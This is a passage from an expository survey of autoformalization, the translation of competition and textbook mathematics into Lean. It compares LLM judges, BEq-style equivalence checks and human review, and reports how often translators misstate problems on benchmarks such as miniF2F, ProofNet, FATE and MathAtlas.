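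Huang and colleagues also warn that the rejection rate falls to 52.31% on miniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet when a model draws eight samples per problem. These figures are Qwen2.5-7B's rates for rejecting a single wrong sample, about 92% and 80%, raised to the eighth power. They give the chance that the check rejects all eight samples when all are wrong, assuming its errors are independent. If one accepted sample counts as success, a system that produced eight wrong translations of a ProofNet exercise would get credit 84% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 41%. The true figures are probably lower, since wrong translations of the same exercise tend to resemble each other and a judge that rejects one will often reject the rest. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by checking only the first sample that compiled.

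Judges also do worse on harder mathematics. For the MA-Align test, Patel and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b translate 200 definitions and statements from graduate textbooks, kept only translations that compiled, and had people label each one right or wrong. They chose the items so that about half the translations were right, which means guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with the labels. CriticLean is a family of models trained to judge translations, and CriticLeanBench is an older test with easier mathematics.

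| Judge | CriticLeanBench | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean 32B | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

The smaller CriticLean model does well on the older test but little better than guessing on graduate-level statements. GPT-5.2's prompt contained examples from the same textbooks, which gave it some help. Patel and colleagues still chose CriticLean 32B to score their main benchmark, partly because GPT-5.2 was expensive. The MathAtlas figures therefore come from a judge that is wrong about one time in four or five.

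### Proving two statements equivalent

An equivalence check avoids opinion by asking for proofs. Given a reference statement and a candidate translation, it tries to derive each from the other. Suppose the reference is Euclid's theorem as stated earlier, and a model writes it slightly differently:

```
theorem reference : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by sorry
theorem candidate : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime := by sorry
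```

To prove the candidate from the reference, take any n. By the reference, there is a prime p with n < p. Then n ≤ p, so the candidate holds.

Conversely, the candidate implies the reference. For any natural number n, applying the candidate to n + 1 gives a prime p with n + 1 ≤ p, which means n < p, as the reference requires.

The two statements are therefore equivalent. Neither derivation uses Euclid's argument or any fact about primes. Each only rearranges what its starting statement provides, which is good evidence that the two mean the same thing.

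Proving the reverse implication requires applying the candidate to n + 1. A search that applied it only to n would get n ≤ p and fail, because p might equal n, even though the statements are equivalent. A failed search therefore shows only that this program found no proof with its tactics and time limit.

In *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026), a search program compared translations of a 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem about an average of 90 terms. It proved the reference translation equivalent to a version that divides each term by 90 instead of dividing the whole sum. It failed on a model's translation that also numbered the terms differently, although people had proved that version equivalent by hand. With 8.9 times as much computing time, the program accepted at most three more of 407 equivalent pairs.

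The standard automatic checks are BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) and BEq+. Both work roughly like the check above. They assume one statement as a theorem, with `sorry` as its proof, search for a proof of the other, and then swap the roles. BEq first runs `exact?`, a tactic that looks for a single fact that finishes the proof. If that fails, a language model tries to write a proof using only eleven permitted tactics.

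Poiroux and colleagues designed BEq+ to do without the language model. It runs a fixed list of strategies in each direction:

1. Try `exact?`, and accept the result only if it uses the assumed theorem.
2. Match the conclusions of the two theorems, then try to derive the hypotheses of the assumed theorem from those of the goal.
3. Establish the conclusion of the assumed theorem as an intermediate step, and try to finish from there.

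BEq+ accepts the pair if both directions succeed. It runs on an ordinary processor and needs no graphics card.

### Why the search has to be limited

The prover is restricted because a stronger one, though it would miss fewer equivalent pairs, could also accept pairs with different meanings. In logic, "P if and only if Q" means only that P and Q are both true or both false, so any two theorems are equivalent in this sense, even if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A prover can derive the second from the first by proving the second directly, without using the first.

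An equivalence check can accept a wrong translation if the prover is allowed to cite any library theorem. Suppose a model drops primality from Euclid's theorem and writes only that for every n there is a larger number p. The reference statement easily implies this. The translation doesn't help prove the reference statement, but Mathlib already contains Euclid's theorem, so an unrestricted prover can cite it instead. The kernel accepts both proofs, and the check counts the trivial statement as equivalent to the real one.

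Two false statements are also equivalent. For example, Buzzard's first attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 5. A prover that assumes the faulty Fermat statement can substitute zeros and reach a contradiction, from which anything follows, including 2 + 2 = 5. Assuming 2 + 2 = 5 also leads to a contradiction, from which the faulty Fermat statement follows.

Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with a modern model by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 104 pairs that people had judged not equivalent. It succeeded on 45 when told to use any technique that worked, and on 43 when told to find the shortest proof. Better provers will presumably succeed more often. The shortcut requires the prover to settle at least one of the statements independently of the other, so it is less of a danger for open problems than for textbook exercises.

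Some published checks come close to the unrestricted version. *ProofBridge* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro try to prove that a translation holds if and only if the reference does. Gemini first tries `rfl`, which succeeds only if the two statements are the same after Lean unfolds the definitions. A proof by `rfl` is convincing, but any other proof needs to be examined more closely.

BEq and BEq+ are much stricter but still make this kind of mistake. For an exercise from Rudin's analysis textbook, the reference statement is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The candidate translation is only that the sets are disjoint if their intersection is empty, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted the two as equivalent because Mathlib has a theorem that proves the reference directly. *AIProver* (2026) points out that BEq+ can likewise accept a special case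 of an easy theorem as equivalent to the whole theorem. Because a yes-or-no verdict also treats a slightly weaker translation like an unrelated one, *AIProver* gives half credit when only one direction of the equivalence is proved.

In SemantEq, the method of Li and colleagues, any prover may write the proof, and a program then checks that the finished proof turns one statement into the other using only permitted steps, such as reordering conditions or rewriting with an equation from the library. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs using the best of four prompts, the program accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs.

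### How well BEq+ agrees with people

Poiroux and colleagues built the dataset ProofNetVerif to test such checks. It contains 3,752 model translations of ProofNet exercises, each with a reference statement and a human label, and 1,142 are labelled faithful. BEq+ accepted about 550 of the faithful translations and rejected about 590 (48.3% recall). It also accepted about 11 unfaithful ones (98.0% precision). A stricter variant that uses only `exact?` accepted no unfaithful translations, but its recall was 30.9%.

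Acceptance by BEq+ is therefore strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but rejection is much weaker evidence of an error, since nearly one in five rejected translations was faithful. Scores based on BEq+ also understate accuracy, as when people judged 45.1% of GPT-4o's best set of ProofNet translations correct and BEq+ accepted 23.4%. BEq+ is better at ranking systems than at measuring their accuracy. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human scores, compared with 0.655 for compile rate.

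Some of the apparent misses were mistakes in the labels. Li and colleagues reviewed pairs from the test half of ProofNetVerif and changed 102 of 471 labels from equivalent to not equivalent, most often because the translation added a claim. With the new labels, the recall of BEq+ rises from 48.8% to 61.8%, and that of SemantEq's search program from 51.4% to 65.6%. However, Li and colleagues reviewed only pairs labelled equivalent, and they picked most of the 102 because their own programs had failed to prove them equivalent. People made every final decision, but choosing pairs this way could only raise the recall of their method.

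*ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 1,247 translations that seven experts had labelled as equivalent to the reference or not. The last row of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how a method that accepted every translation would score.

| Method | miniF2F precision | miniF2F recall | ProofNet precision | ProofNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 8.8% | 100% | 3.7% |
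| BLEU, at its best threshold | 82.3% | 73.9% | 72.3% | 43.9% |
| LLM judge, majority of 16 votes | 91.0% | 31.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| BEq | 98.6% | 45.8% | 98.8% | 32.8% |
| Accepting everything | 73.9% | 100% | 58.7% | 100% |

BLEU's 82% on miniF2F is less impressive than it seems because 74% of the translations were equivalent anyway. The judge's 67% on ProofNet is less impressive for the same reason. Only the two methods that require identical text or a proof are reliable when they accept a translation, and both miss most of the equivalent ones.

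### Human review

Human review is the standard for testing all the other methods. An expert who knows both Lean and the subject reads the source and the translation, looks up any unfamiliar definitions and decides whether the two mean the same thing. This is slow. Poiroux and colleagues judged every translation twice to reduce mistakes, but reviewers still disagree with one another.

Reviewers may also disagree because some compare the translation with the textbook and others with a reference translation. Rudin's Exercise 1.4 is to prove that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most an upper bound. Rudin's ordered sets are total, meaning that any two elements can be compared, but the ProofNet reference states the theorem for partial orders, where some pairs cannot be. A translation that assumes a total order is therefore faithful to Rudin but weaker than the reference, so a reviewer using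 the textbook should accept it and one using the reference should reject it. The opposite happens when a translation copies a mistake in the reference, because it then matches the reference but not the textbook.

### What else changes the score

The number of translations sampled can affect the score more than the choice of model. Poiroux and colleagues drew up to 1,000 translations per exercise from a small open model and counted an exercise as solved if BEq+ accepted any of them. The score rose from 4.11% with one sample to 40.54% with 1,000. The higher figure measures what the model can occasionally produce. A user with no reference statement would get less, because they could not pick out the right translation. Poiroux and colleagues also tested a more realistic procedure. GPT-4o wrote 50 translations, and a program discarded those that did not compile and picked one that resembled the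 others. Accuracy by human review rose from 31.0% to 45.1%.

A system's score also depends on whether it is calculated over all translations or only those that compile. On definitions in MathAtlas, 28.5% of the best system's translations compiled, and the judge rated 58.5% of those faithful, so 16.7% of all its translations both compiled and were rated faithful. The 58.5% figure indicates how far to trust a translation that has already compiled, while the 16.7% figure measures how often the system succeeds. A system whose translations compile only for easy exercises can score high on the first measure and low on the second.

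A score also depends on how many faithful wordings the method accepts. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of BEq on pairs of translations of the same statement that their two judges had accepted. BEq proved all 46 pairs equivalent when the two translations were essentially the same text, but only 67 of 137 when they used different encodings. Papers also use different versions of BEq. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), for example, uses only `exact?`, so its scores would be lower than the full procedure's on the same translations.

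*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single comparison with several smaller ones. Each problem has a set of simpler theorems that together are equivalent to the intended one. A translation must imply each of them, and together they must imply the translation. For example, if the intended theorem says that A implies both B and C, the simpler theorems are "A implies B" and "A implies C". This test agreed with experts on 98.8% of outputs, compared with 80.6% for BEq+ and 17.8% for compile rate. The BEq+ figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the outputs were wrong, so a test that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts most of the time.

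## How often are competition problems mistranslated?

In 2022, a general language model correctly translated about a quarter of the competition problems it was given. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (*Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, 2022) asked Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, to translate 150 random problems from the MATH dataset into Isabelle, 50 each from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra. The prompt contained ten sample translations, and each problem came with its answer, so the model did not have to solve anything. The researchers checked the output by hand and judged 38 translations perfect (17 in number theory, 13 in algebra and 8 in intermediate algebra).

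Some of the other 112 had errors that Isabelle would catch, so not all of them were misformalizations. The most common fault, in 46 problems, was failing to match a phrase with the right concept in Isabelle's library. For example, in a problem about a "linear function", Codex used a concept called `linear` without defining it, as if Isabelle already had it. In 26 cases, the problem text itself was incomplete or unclear.

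The errors did little harm to Wu and colleagues' work, which used the machine-translated statements to train a prover. The prover's score on miniF2F rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. A prover can learn from any statement it proves, even one that doesn't match its source. But determining whether a particular problem has been solved requires a faithful translation of that problem.

### Herald and Kimina on miniF2F

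By 2025, reported accuracy on miniF2F had reached 97%, but a language model had done the grading. Ospanov and colleagues repeated the measurement with human experts. They tested the specialized translators Herald and Kimina with a single attempt per problem (@1) and with up to 128 attempts (@128). The automated judge used back-translation, with DeepSeek-V3 comparing the resulting English with the original problem. Lean experts then checked the formal translations. At @128, they read only the first translation that compiled for each problem.

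| Translator and half of miniF2F | Judge, @128 | Experts, @128 | Judge, @1 | Experts, @1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald, test | 97.5% | 62.7% | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald, validation | 97.1% | 69.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Kimina, test | 98.4% | 90.6% | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina, validation | 98.4% | 88.1% | 57.8% | 82.0% |

The judge's figure is far too high at 128 attempts and, for Kimina especially, far too low at one. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge hallucinates more when it has more translations to assess. But its figure probably counts a problem as solved when any of the 128 attempts passes, which would be a simpler explanation for the high figure. The judge's mistakes would then add up, as with the eight samples per problem discussed earlier. If it wrongly accepts 3% of translations, independently, it will pass a problem with 128 wrong ones 98% of the time. The experts gave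 each problem only one chance, so Herald's 35-point gap would reflect the unequal number of chances as well as the judge's mistakes.

The table also gives a lower bound on misformalizations. The judge could accept only translations that compiled, so at least 238 of the 244 test problems had a Herald translation that compiled. The experts approved 153. At least 85 of Herald's translations, more than a third of those that compiled, therefore misstated the problem. The same subtraction for Kimina gives at least 19 out of 240, or about 8%.

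The general model o4-mini had up to ten attempts, received the compiler's error messages between them, and stopped at the first translation that compiled. Experts approved 46.3% of its translations on the test half and 47.1% on the validation half, the lowest scores of the three models. But in the earlier breakdown of failures, Lean had rejected four in five of o4-mini's failed translations. If that breakdown holds here, only about one problem in ten ended in a misformalization, close to Kimina's rate and well below Herald's. That would be nearly a fifth of the translations that compiled.

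### The original contest wording

miniF2F often words a problem more gently than the contest did, for instance by including the answer. Ospanov and colleagues therefore released two corrected versions. The simplified version, v2s, repairs the mistakes but still gives the answers. The competition version, v2c, restores the contest wording, keeps multiple-choice options and leaves the answer for the solver to find.

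With 128 attempts, Kimina did as well on v2s as on the original, with experts approving 91.0% of its test translations. On v2c, the competition version, they approved only 75.4%, and its validation score fell from 88.1% to 76.6%. Herald's validation score fell from 69.7% to 60.2%. The automated judge's acceptance rate hardly changed, staying above 98% for Kimina's v2c translations.

In a 2003 AMC problem, the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and contestants must choose a possible first term from five options. The first term can be 2√3/3 or −2√3/3, but only the negative value is among the options. Kimina translated the problem as a claim that the first term of every such sequence is one of the five options, which is false because the first term could be 2√3/3. It should have translated "possible" as "there is" instead of "for all". Of the three models, only o4-mini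 translated this version correctly.

With a single attempt, the specialized models' test scores also fell on v2s, Kimina's from 88.1% to 79.5% and Herald's from 55.3% to 51.6%, while o4-mini's rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialized models had seen parts of miniF2F in training and did worse when the wording changed. Kimina's score did not fall at @128, which complicates this explanation. The experts read the first translation that compiled, so extra attempts help mainly when the first attempt fails to compile. The new wording therefore seems to have made Kimina's Lean text compile less often without making it less faithful. That could still reflect memorization, because a model that remembers the Lean text of a problem will make fewer syntax errors in it.

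### From the problem to a proof

Ospanov and colleagues solved about 36% of miniF2F's problems by combining a translator with a prover. The combination should solve about 67% if the translator is right 97% of the time and the prover can prove 69% of the formal statements.

In this test, experts kept the first translation that compiled and was faithful to its source. A prover then had 32 attempts to prove it. If the prover succeeded, the experts compared the theorem it had proved with the original problem and gave no credit if they considered the theorem excessively simplified. The table shows the results for five provers on the test half, with Kimina as the translator.

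| Prover | Proves miniF2F's own Lean statement | Proves Kimina's translation | Gets credit after the comparison | Gets credit on v2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 42.2% | 24.2% | 41.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.0% | 27.9% | 47.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 60.2% | 35.2% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 69.7% | 40.2% | 60.2% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | 82.0% | 77.5% | 49.2% | 69.7% |

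The headline figure of 36% roughly matches the row for Kimina's own prover. This prover's score fell by 5 points when Kimina's translations replaced miniF2F's Lean statements, and by another 25 after the comparison with the original problems. For the other provers, the first drop was between 4 and 10 points and the second between 18 and 30.

Mistranslation can explain less than 10 of the 25 points, because experts had rejected less than 10% of Kimina's translations as unfaithful to miniF2F's wording. The results on v2s suggest that the benchmark caused the rest. There, the same translator and prover proved 62.3% of the problems and got credit for 58.6%, a loss of less than 4 points. Wang and colleagues also left miniF2F out when they collected correct translations for FormalRx, because of mismatches of this kind.

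With a weaker translator, the loss is split differently between translation and simplified problems. When Kimina's prover used Herald's translations, its score fell from 65.2% to 41.0%, and then to 27.5% after the comparison. The translator accounted for about 24 points of that drop and the simplified problems for 13.5.

The comparison also required more than faithfulness. One miniF2F problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The Lean version takes real numbers a, b, c and d such that (a, b) and (c, d) lie on both the curve and the line, with a ≠ c, and concludes that the distance between the points is √10. Ospanov and colleagues class this as excessively simplified because the contestant would have to set up these equations, though most mathematicians would accept it as the same problem. The 25 points therefore include problems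 that became easier as well as problems whose meaning changed, and the 36% does not measure how often the pipeline proves the right theorem.

### How many translations survive review

To build the *FormalMATH* benchmark, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used translation models they had trained themselves. They report how many translations were left after each of four checks. First, the translations had to compile. Several general models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked each statement by back-translation, and a statement passed only if all of them accepted it. Next, a prover tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement. In one case, it tested the number 7 to refute a claim that the only numbers with a certain property were 6, 9 and 15. Finally, twelve people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists read the remaining statements.

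| After this check | Share of statements left |
|---|---|
| The statement compiles | 92.4% |
| All the models judge it faithful | 32.7% |
| The prover fails to disprove it | 30.1% |
| Experts approve it | 21.7% |

The experts kept 72.09% of the statements that reached them. More than a quarter were therefore still wrong after compiling, passing every judge and surviving an attempt to disprove them. The true share is probably higher, because experts miss mistakes too. For example, the problems about divisors and about the sets M and N, both described earlier, passed all four checks and entered the benchmark.

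The sequence is weaker evidence of how often the translators erred in the first place, because nobody checked the statements that the models discarded, and a rule that requires unanimity will discard many correct ones. The disproofs and the expert rejections together removed 11 of the original 92.4 points, so at least 12% of the statements that compiled were wrong. If every discarded statement was wrong, the figure would be 77%. The judges unanimously accepted about 30% of the statements from high-school competitions, but only 4.63% of those from HardMath, a collection of university-level applied mathematics problems.

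### Harder contests

miniF2F is old and relatively easy, and models do worse on other contests. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, trained a model to write a translation, criticize it and revise it before giving a final version. They compared it with other models on miniF2F, on 644 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, and on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Each cell of the table gives the share of translations that compiled, followed by the share that also satisfied an LLM judge.

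| Model | miniF2F | Putnam | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.9% / 66.0% | 61.6% / 45.8% | 13.3% / 13.3% |
| Kimina | 92.6% / 67.6% | 69.7% / 25.1% | 80.0% / 16.7% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 97.1% / 82.0% | 74.2% / 41.4% | 66.7% / 26.7% |
| ReForm-8B | 98.4% / 87.7% | 81.9% / 57.3% | 83.3% / 46.7% |
| ReForm-32B | 97.1% / 91.4% | 83.1% / 62.3% | 86.7% / 66.7% |

Kimina's AIME results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on the compiler, because 24 of its 30 translations compiled in Lean but the judge accepted only 5. Only four of GPT-5's AIME translations compiled, and the judge accepted all four. On the Putnam problems, the judge rejected about a quarter of the compiling translations from both GPT-5 and ReForm-32B, compared with 6% or 7% on miniF2F.

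These figures are better for comparing contests than for estimating a model's true accuracy. The judge passed 67.6% of Kimina's translations on the test half of miniF2F, while the experts working with Ospanov and colleagues approved 88.1% at a single attempt. Either the judge was too strict with Kimina or the two teams had different standards. For ReForm-8B, Chen and colleagues also had people check the miniF2F translations and found 86.1% correct, close to the judge's 87.7%. The judge and the human checkers may still have disagreed about individual statements, but the human-checked error rate of about 14% is close to the 12% that experts found for Kimina.

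### Olympiad geometry in 2026

The human-checked figures for miniF2F are all for systems from 2025. Newer work often uses a model to do the grading. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested seven models on problems from miniF2F and MATH, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign all the faithfulness scores. For geometry, however, people have checked the translations of a 2026 model.

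Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 200 geometry problems in *MechGeo*, including 43 from past International Mathematical Olympiads. When they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to translate each problem directly into Lean in one attempt, 98 translations compiled. They then had Claude describe the problems in a small language designed for geometry, and an ordinary program converted those descriptions into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the results, Claude revised the ones that scored badly, and all 200 final statements compiled.

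Three experts voted on each of the 200 statements and found 157 (78.5%) faithful. A proving system built on GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to prove or refute all 200.

| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Neither in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |

The experts approved the 22 refuted statements in the top row by mistake, since these statements are false although the original problems are sound. With the 43 statements the experts rejected, that makes at least 65 misformalizations among 200 statements, or 32.5%. The 17 proved statements in the bottom row are more dangerous, because each has a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They make up 12% of the statements the system proved.

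This error rate is much higher than Kimina's on miniF2F, but miniF2F has almost no geometry, and much of a geometry problem's meaning is in its diagram. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the infinite line through B and C, on the segment BC, or on the segment but not at B or C. All three versions compile, and a reader who has the diagram in mind may not notice which one the Lean statement uses.

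The system proved 29 of the 43 olympiad statements, which Shen and colleagues inspected and found faithful. It refuted the other 14, usually because the translation omitted a condition on the order of points or allowed a degenerate figure. In a 2007 problem, for example, ABCD is a parallelogram, but the Lean version did not require A, B and C to form a triangle. The counterexample puts all four corners on one line, with B and C at the same point. After experts added the missing conditions, the system proved all 14.

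## How often are university textbook statements mistranslated?

University textbook statements are harder to translate than most competition problems. Competition problems usually involve numbers, sums and inequalities, while a textbook exercise may involve normal subgroups, compact spaces or analytic functions, and the translator has to know how Mathlib defines these. In 2023, a language model correctly translated about one in seven such exercises. By October 2026, two leading models wrote Lean that compiled for about 95% of the statements in one textbook benchmark. Few of the rejected translations turned out to be wrong, but nobody has audited the accepted ones.

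### ProofNet from 13% to 45%

Azerbayev and colleagues chose exercises for ProofNet that suit formalization. They left out word problems, exercises that ask for an unknown quantity, and topics such as combinatorics and Euclidean geometry, where Mathlib was immature. They also avoided theorems that Mathlib already contained or would probably add, since a model might have seen the Lean version in training. ProofNet scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle a whole textbook.

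The researchers tested Codex, which Wu and colleagues had already tried on competition problems, and a human expert judged its output. With the same sample translations in every prompt, 23.7% of Codex's translations compiled and 13.4% were correct. The researchers then searched Mathlib for the four statements most similar to Codex's first attempt and put those in the prompt instead. The compile rate nearly doubled, to 45.2%, but accuracy rose only to 16.1%.

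The better prompt also produced far more misformalizations, which rose from about 10% of all exercises to 29%. For every eight additional translations that compiled, the number of correct ones rose by only about one. Azerbayev and colleagues nevertheless recommended the compile rate as a stand-in for accuracy when human review costs too much, which is hard to defend given their own figures.

One translation that they print as correct comes from Artin's textbook *Algebra*. The exercise gives an ideal M of a ring R such that every element outside M has a multiplicative inverse, and asks for a proof that M is a maximal ideal and the only one. Codex's translation is faithful to the exercise, but both are false when M = R. In that case no element lies outside M, so the hypothesis holds, but the whole ring is by definition not a maximal ideal. A student would ignore this case, but a program could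 use it to refute the theorem. Slightly faulty exercises like this one also complicate the more recent measurements.

Poiroux and colleagues produced ProofNet# by going through ProofNet three times. Each time, they read all the statements, ran a prover and checked whether its proofs exploited a flaw in the statements, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. They changed only the Lean reference statements, so human verdicts on translations of the original exercises remain comparable. The table compares GPT-4o's human-judged accuracy, given earlier, with that of two small open models.

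| Model | Single attempt | Picked from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.3% | 12.0% |
| Llemma 7B | 10.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 45.1% |

Even GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024, was wrong more often than right. With 50 attempts, a larger version of Llemma produced translations that compiled more often than GPT-4o's but were less accurate, so comparing models by compile rate was again misleading.

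### Easier and harder algebra

*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports human-judged figures for newer translation models. It uses FATE, a series of three algebra benchmarks that increase in difficulty from FATE-M, which covers elementary abstract algebra, to FATE-H and then FATE-X. Each model translated every problem eight times. For FATE-M and FATE-H, the researchers drew one of the eight translations at random, and two experts decided whether it was faithful, settling disagreements by discussion. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other four.

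| Model | FATE-M: compiles | FATE-M: faithful | FATE-H: compiles | FATE-H: faithful | FATE-M: wrong among compiled | FATE-H: wrong among compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 42.7% | 36.0% | 16% | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 75.3% | 68.0% | 38% | 27% | 10% | 29% |
| ReForm-32B | 78.7% | 74.0% | 50% | 41% | 6% | 18% |
| MathForm-8B | 86.7% | 76.7% | 54% | 42% | 12% | 22% |

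Accuracy is 24 to 41 points lower on the harder set than on the easier one. Most of the drop comes from translations that Lean rejects, but the translations that compile are also wrong more often. For ReForm and Goedel-Formalizer, the share of compiling translations that are wrong triples.

Pu and colleagues print two problems that show how each kind of failure happens. One concerns a ring whose field of fractions is isomorphic to the real numbers. The three larger models in the table all failed on it because they used names for the field of fractions, such as `Frac`, that Mathlib does not have. The other concerns a group G with subgroups K and H, where K is a normal subgroup of H. A model's first draft expressed this as `K.Normal`, which compiles but means that K is normal in all of G. That hypothesis is stronger, so the Lean theorem covers fewer cases than the exercise. The corrected version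 spells out the normality condition for elements of H.

The main results in *MathForm* are much higher than the human-judged ones because they count a problem as solved if an LLM judge accepts any of eight translations. By this measure, MathForm-8B scored 97.3% on FATE-M and 63% on FATE-H. The judge's precision and recall on 200 expert-labelled pairs imply that it accepts about 13% of unfaithful translations, and eight attempts give it more chances to do so. The experts did not check any general models, but one of these, Qwen3.7-Plus, scored 77% on FATE-H by the same measure, so the experts' 42% was probably not the best that any model could do in August 2026.

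Scores are lower still on graduate textbooks. MathAtlas, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues, contains about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 such textbooks. The best system at translating statements, ReForm-8B, got 9.8% right according to an LLM judge, and about half of its translations that compiled were unfaithful. Accuracy was lower for concepts that depended on longer chains of earlier definitions. On about 700 items with the longest chains, the best model tested got 2.6% right.

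Those figures make translators look worse than they are. The researchers tested only open models, and a program extracted the items from the books without checking whether they made sense alone. One item calls for two fundamental matrices for "the linear homogeneous system in Example 5.1.11", which nobody could translate without seeing that example. Patel and colleagues tried supplying the preceding text, but the models did slightly worse.

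### 227 statements from four textbooks

The most careful study of textbook statements so far is by Zhang and colleagues, who used 227 statements from four open textbooks: 97 on algebra, 63 on topology, 48 on real analysis and 19 on complex analysis. The complex analysis statements come from a first graduate course and the rest from undergraduate texts. The books contain no Lean statements to compare the translations with, so Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 points out of 10.

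Human reviewers tested this criterion on two systems. The first was Aristotle, which was given 60 randomly chosen statements and returned translations of 59. The criterion's result matched the majority verdict of three reviewers on 54 of them. The majority approved 44 of the 46 translations that passed the criterion, but rejected only 4 of the 7 that compiled in Lean and failed it. The majority judged 47 of the 59 translations faithful, or 80%. Of the 53 that compiled, they judged 6 unfaithful, or about one in nine.

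The second system was an agent that Zhang and colleagues built from GPT-5.2, with tools for searching Mathlib and reading Lean's error messages. An expert checked a random sample of 70 accepted translations and approved 67. Three reviewers read all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the criterion, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. Acceptance is therefore right about 96% of the time across the two systems, but roughly one in five rejected translations is faithful.

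Reviewers also make mistakes. One of Aristotle's translations assumes `HasSum b t`, which in Mathlib means that the series b has the sum t in whatever order its terms are added. For real numbers this is equivalent to absolute convergence, which the textbook did not assume. `HasSum b t` looks as if it says only that b has the sum t, and both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the translation.

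### Sorting the rejections

Zhang and colleagues define a system's gap as its compile rate minus its acceptance rate. Not all of the gap comes from mistranslation, because the judges also reject some faithful translations and some source statements are faulty. The study separated these causes using the reviewers' verdicts for the agent and two models for the other systems. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, classified each rejection as a translation error, a judge's error or the result of a faulty source statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked each classification, and its verdict was final when only one of the two models found a translation error.

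The researchers first tried this review on 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled. It flagged 47 of the 57 that the human majority considered wrong, missing about one in six. It also flagged 4 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful, and Lean confirmed that the review was right about two of them. One had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which its statement is false.

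The table shows the results for eight systems. Every system except the agent had one attempt and no tools. The last column divides the confirmed errors by the number of translations that compiled. It leaves out errors among accepted translations, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap, in points | Translation errors, in points | Wrong among compiled, at least |
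|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 58% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 68% |
| Kimina | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 60% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 47% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 27% |

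The gap alone is a poor measure of reliability. StepFun-Formalizer and Kimina-Prover have the same gap, but a translation that compiles is more than twice as likely to be wrong if it comes from Kimina-Prover. This is partly because Kimina-Prover is built to prove theorems, and both provers in the table often started on a proof when asked only to state the theorem. Experts found Kimina right on nearly nine in ten miniF2F problems, but only about one in eight of its textbook statements was accepted.

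The agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 131 accepted translations and 54 confirmed misformalizations, while GPT-5.2 alone produced 45 and 7. For someone who trusted every translation that compiled, the error rate would have been about twice as high with the agent.

Many of the single-attempt systems' errors are crude, such as tautologies, `True` in place of a concept, or hypotheses that can never hold. The agent's errors can be harder to spot. For example, one textbook theorem is that an analytic function g on a domain has a logarithm exactly when g is never 0 and maps every loop in the domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. In the agent's version, the condition on loops is only that for every loop in the domain, some loop can shrink to a point. This second loop doesn't have to be the image of the first, so a loop that stays at one point always satisfies the condition.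 The Lean theorem therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. This is false because g(z) = z has no logarithm on the plane without 0.

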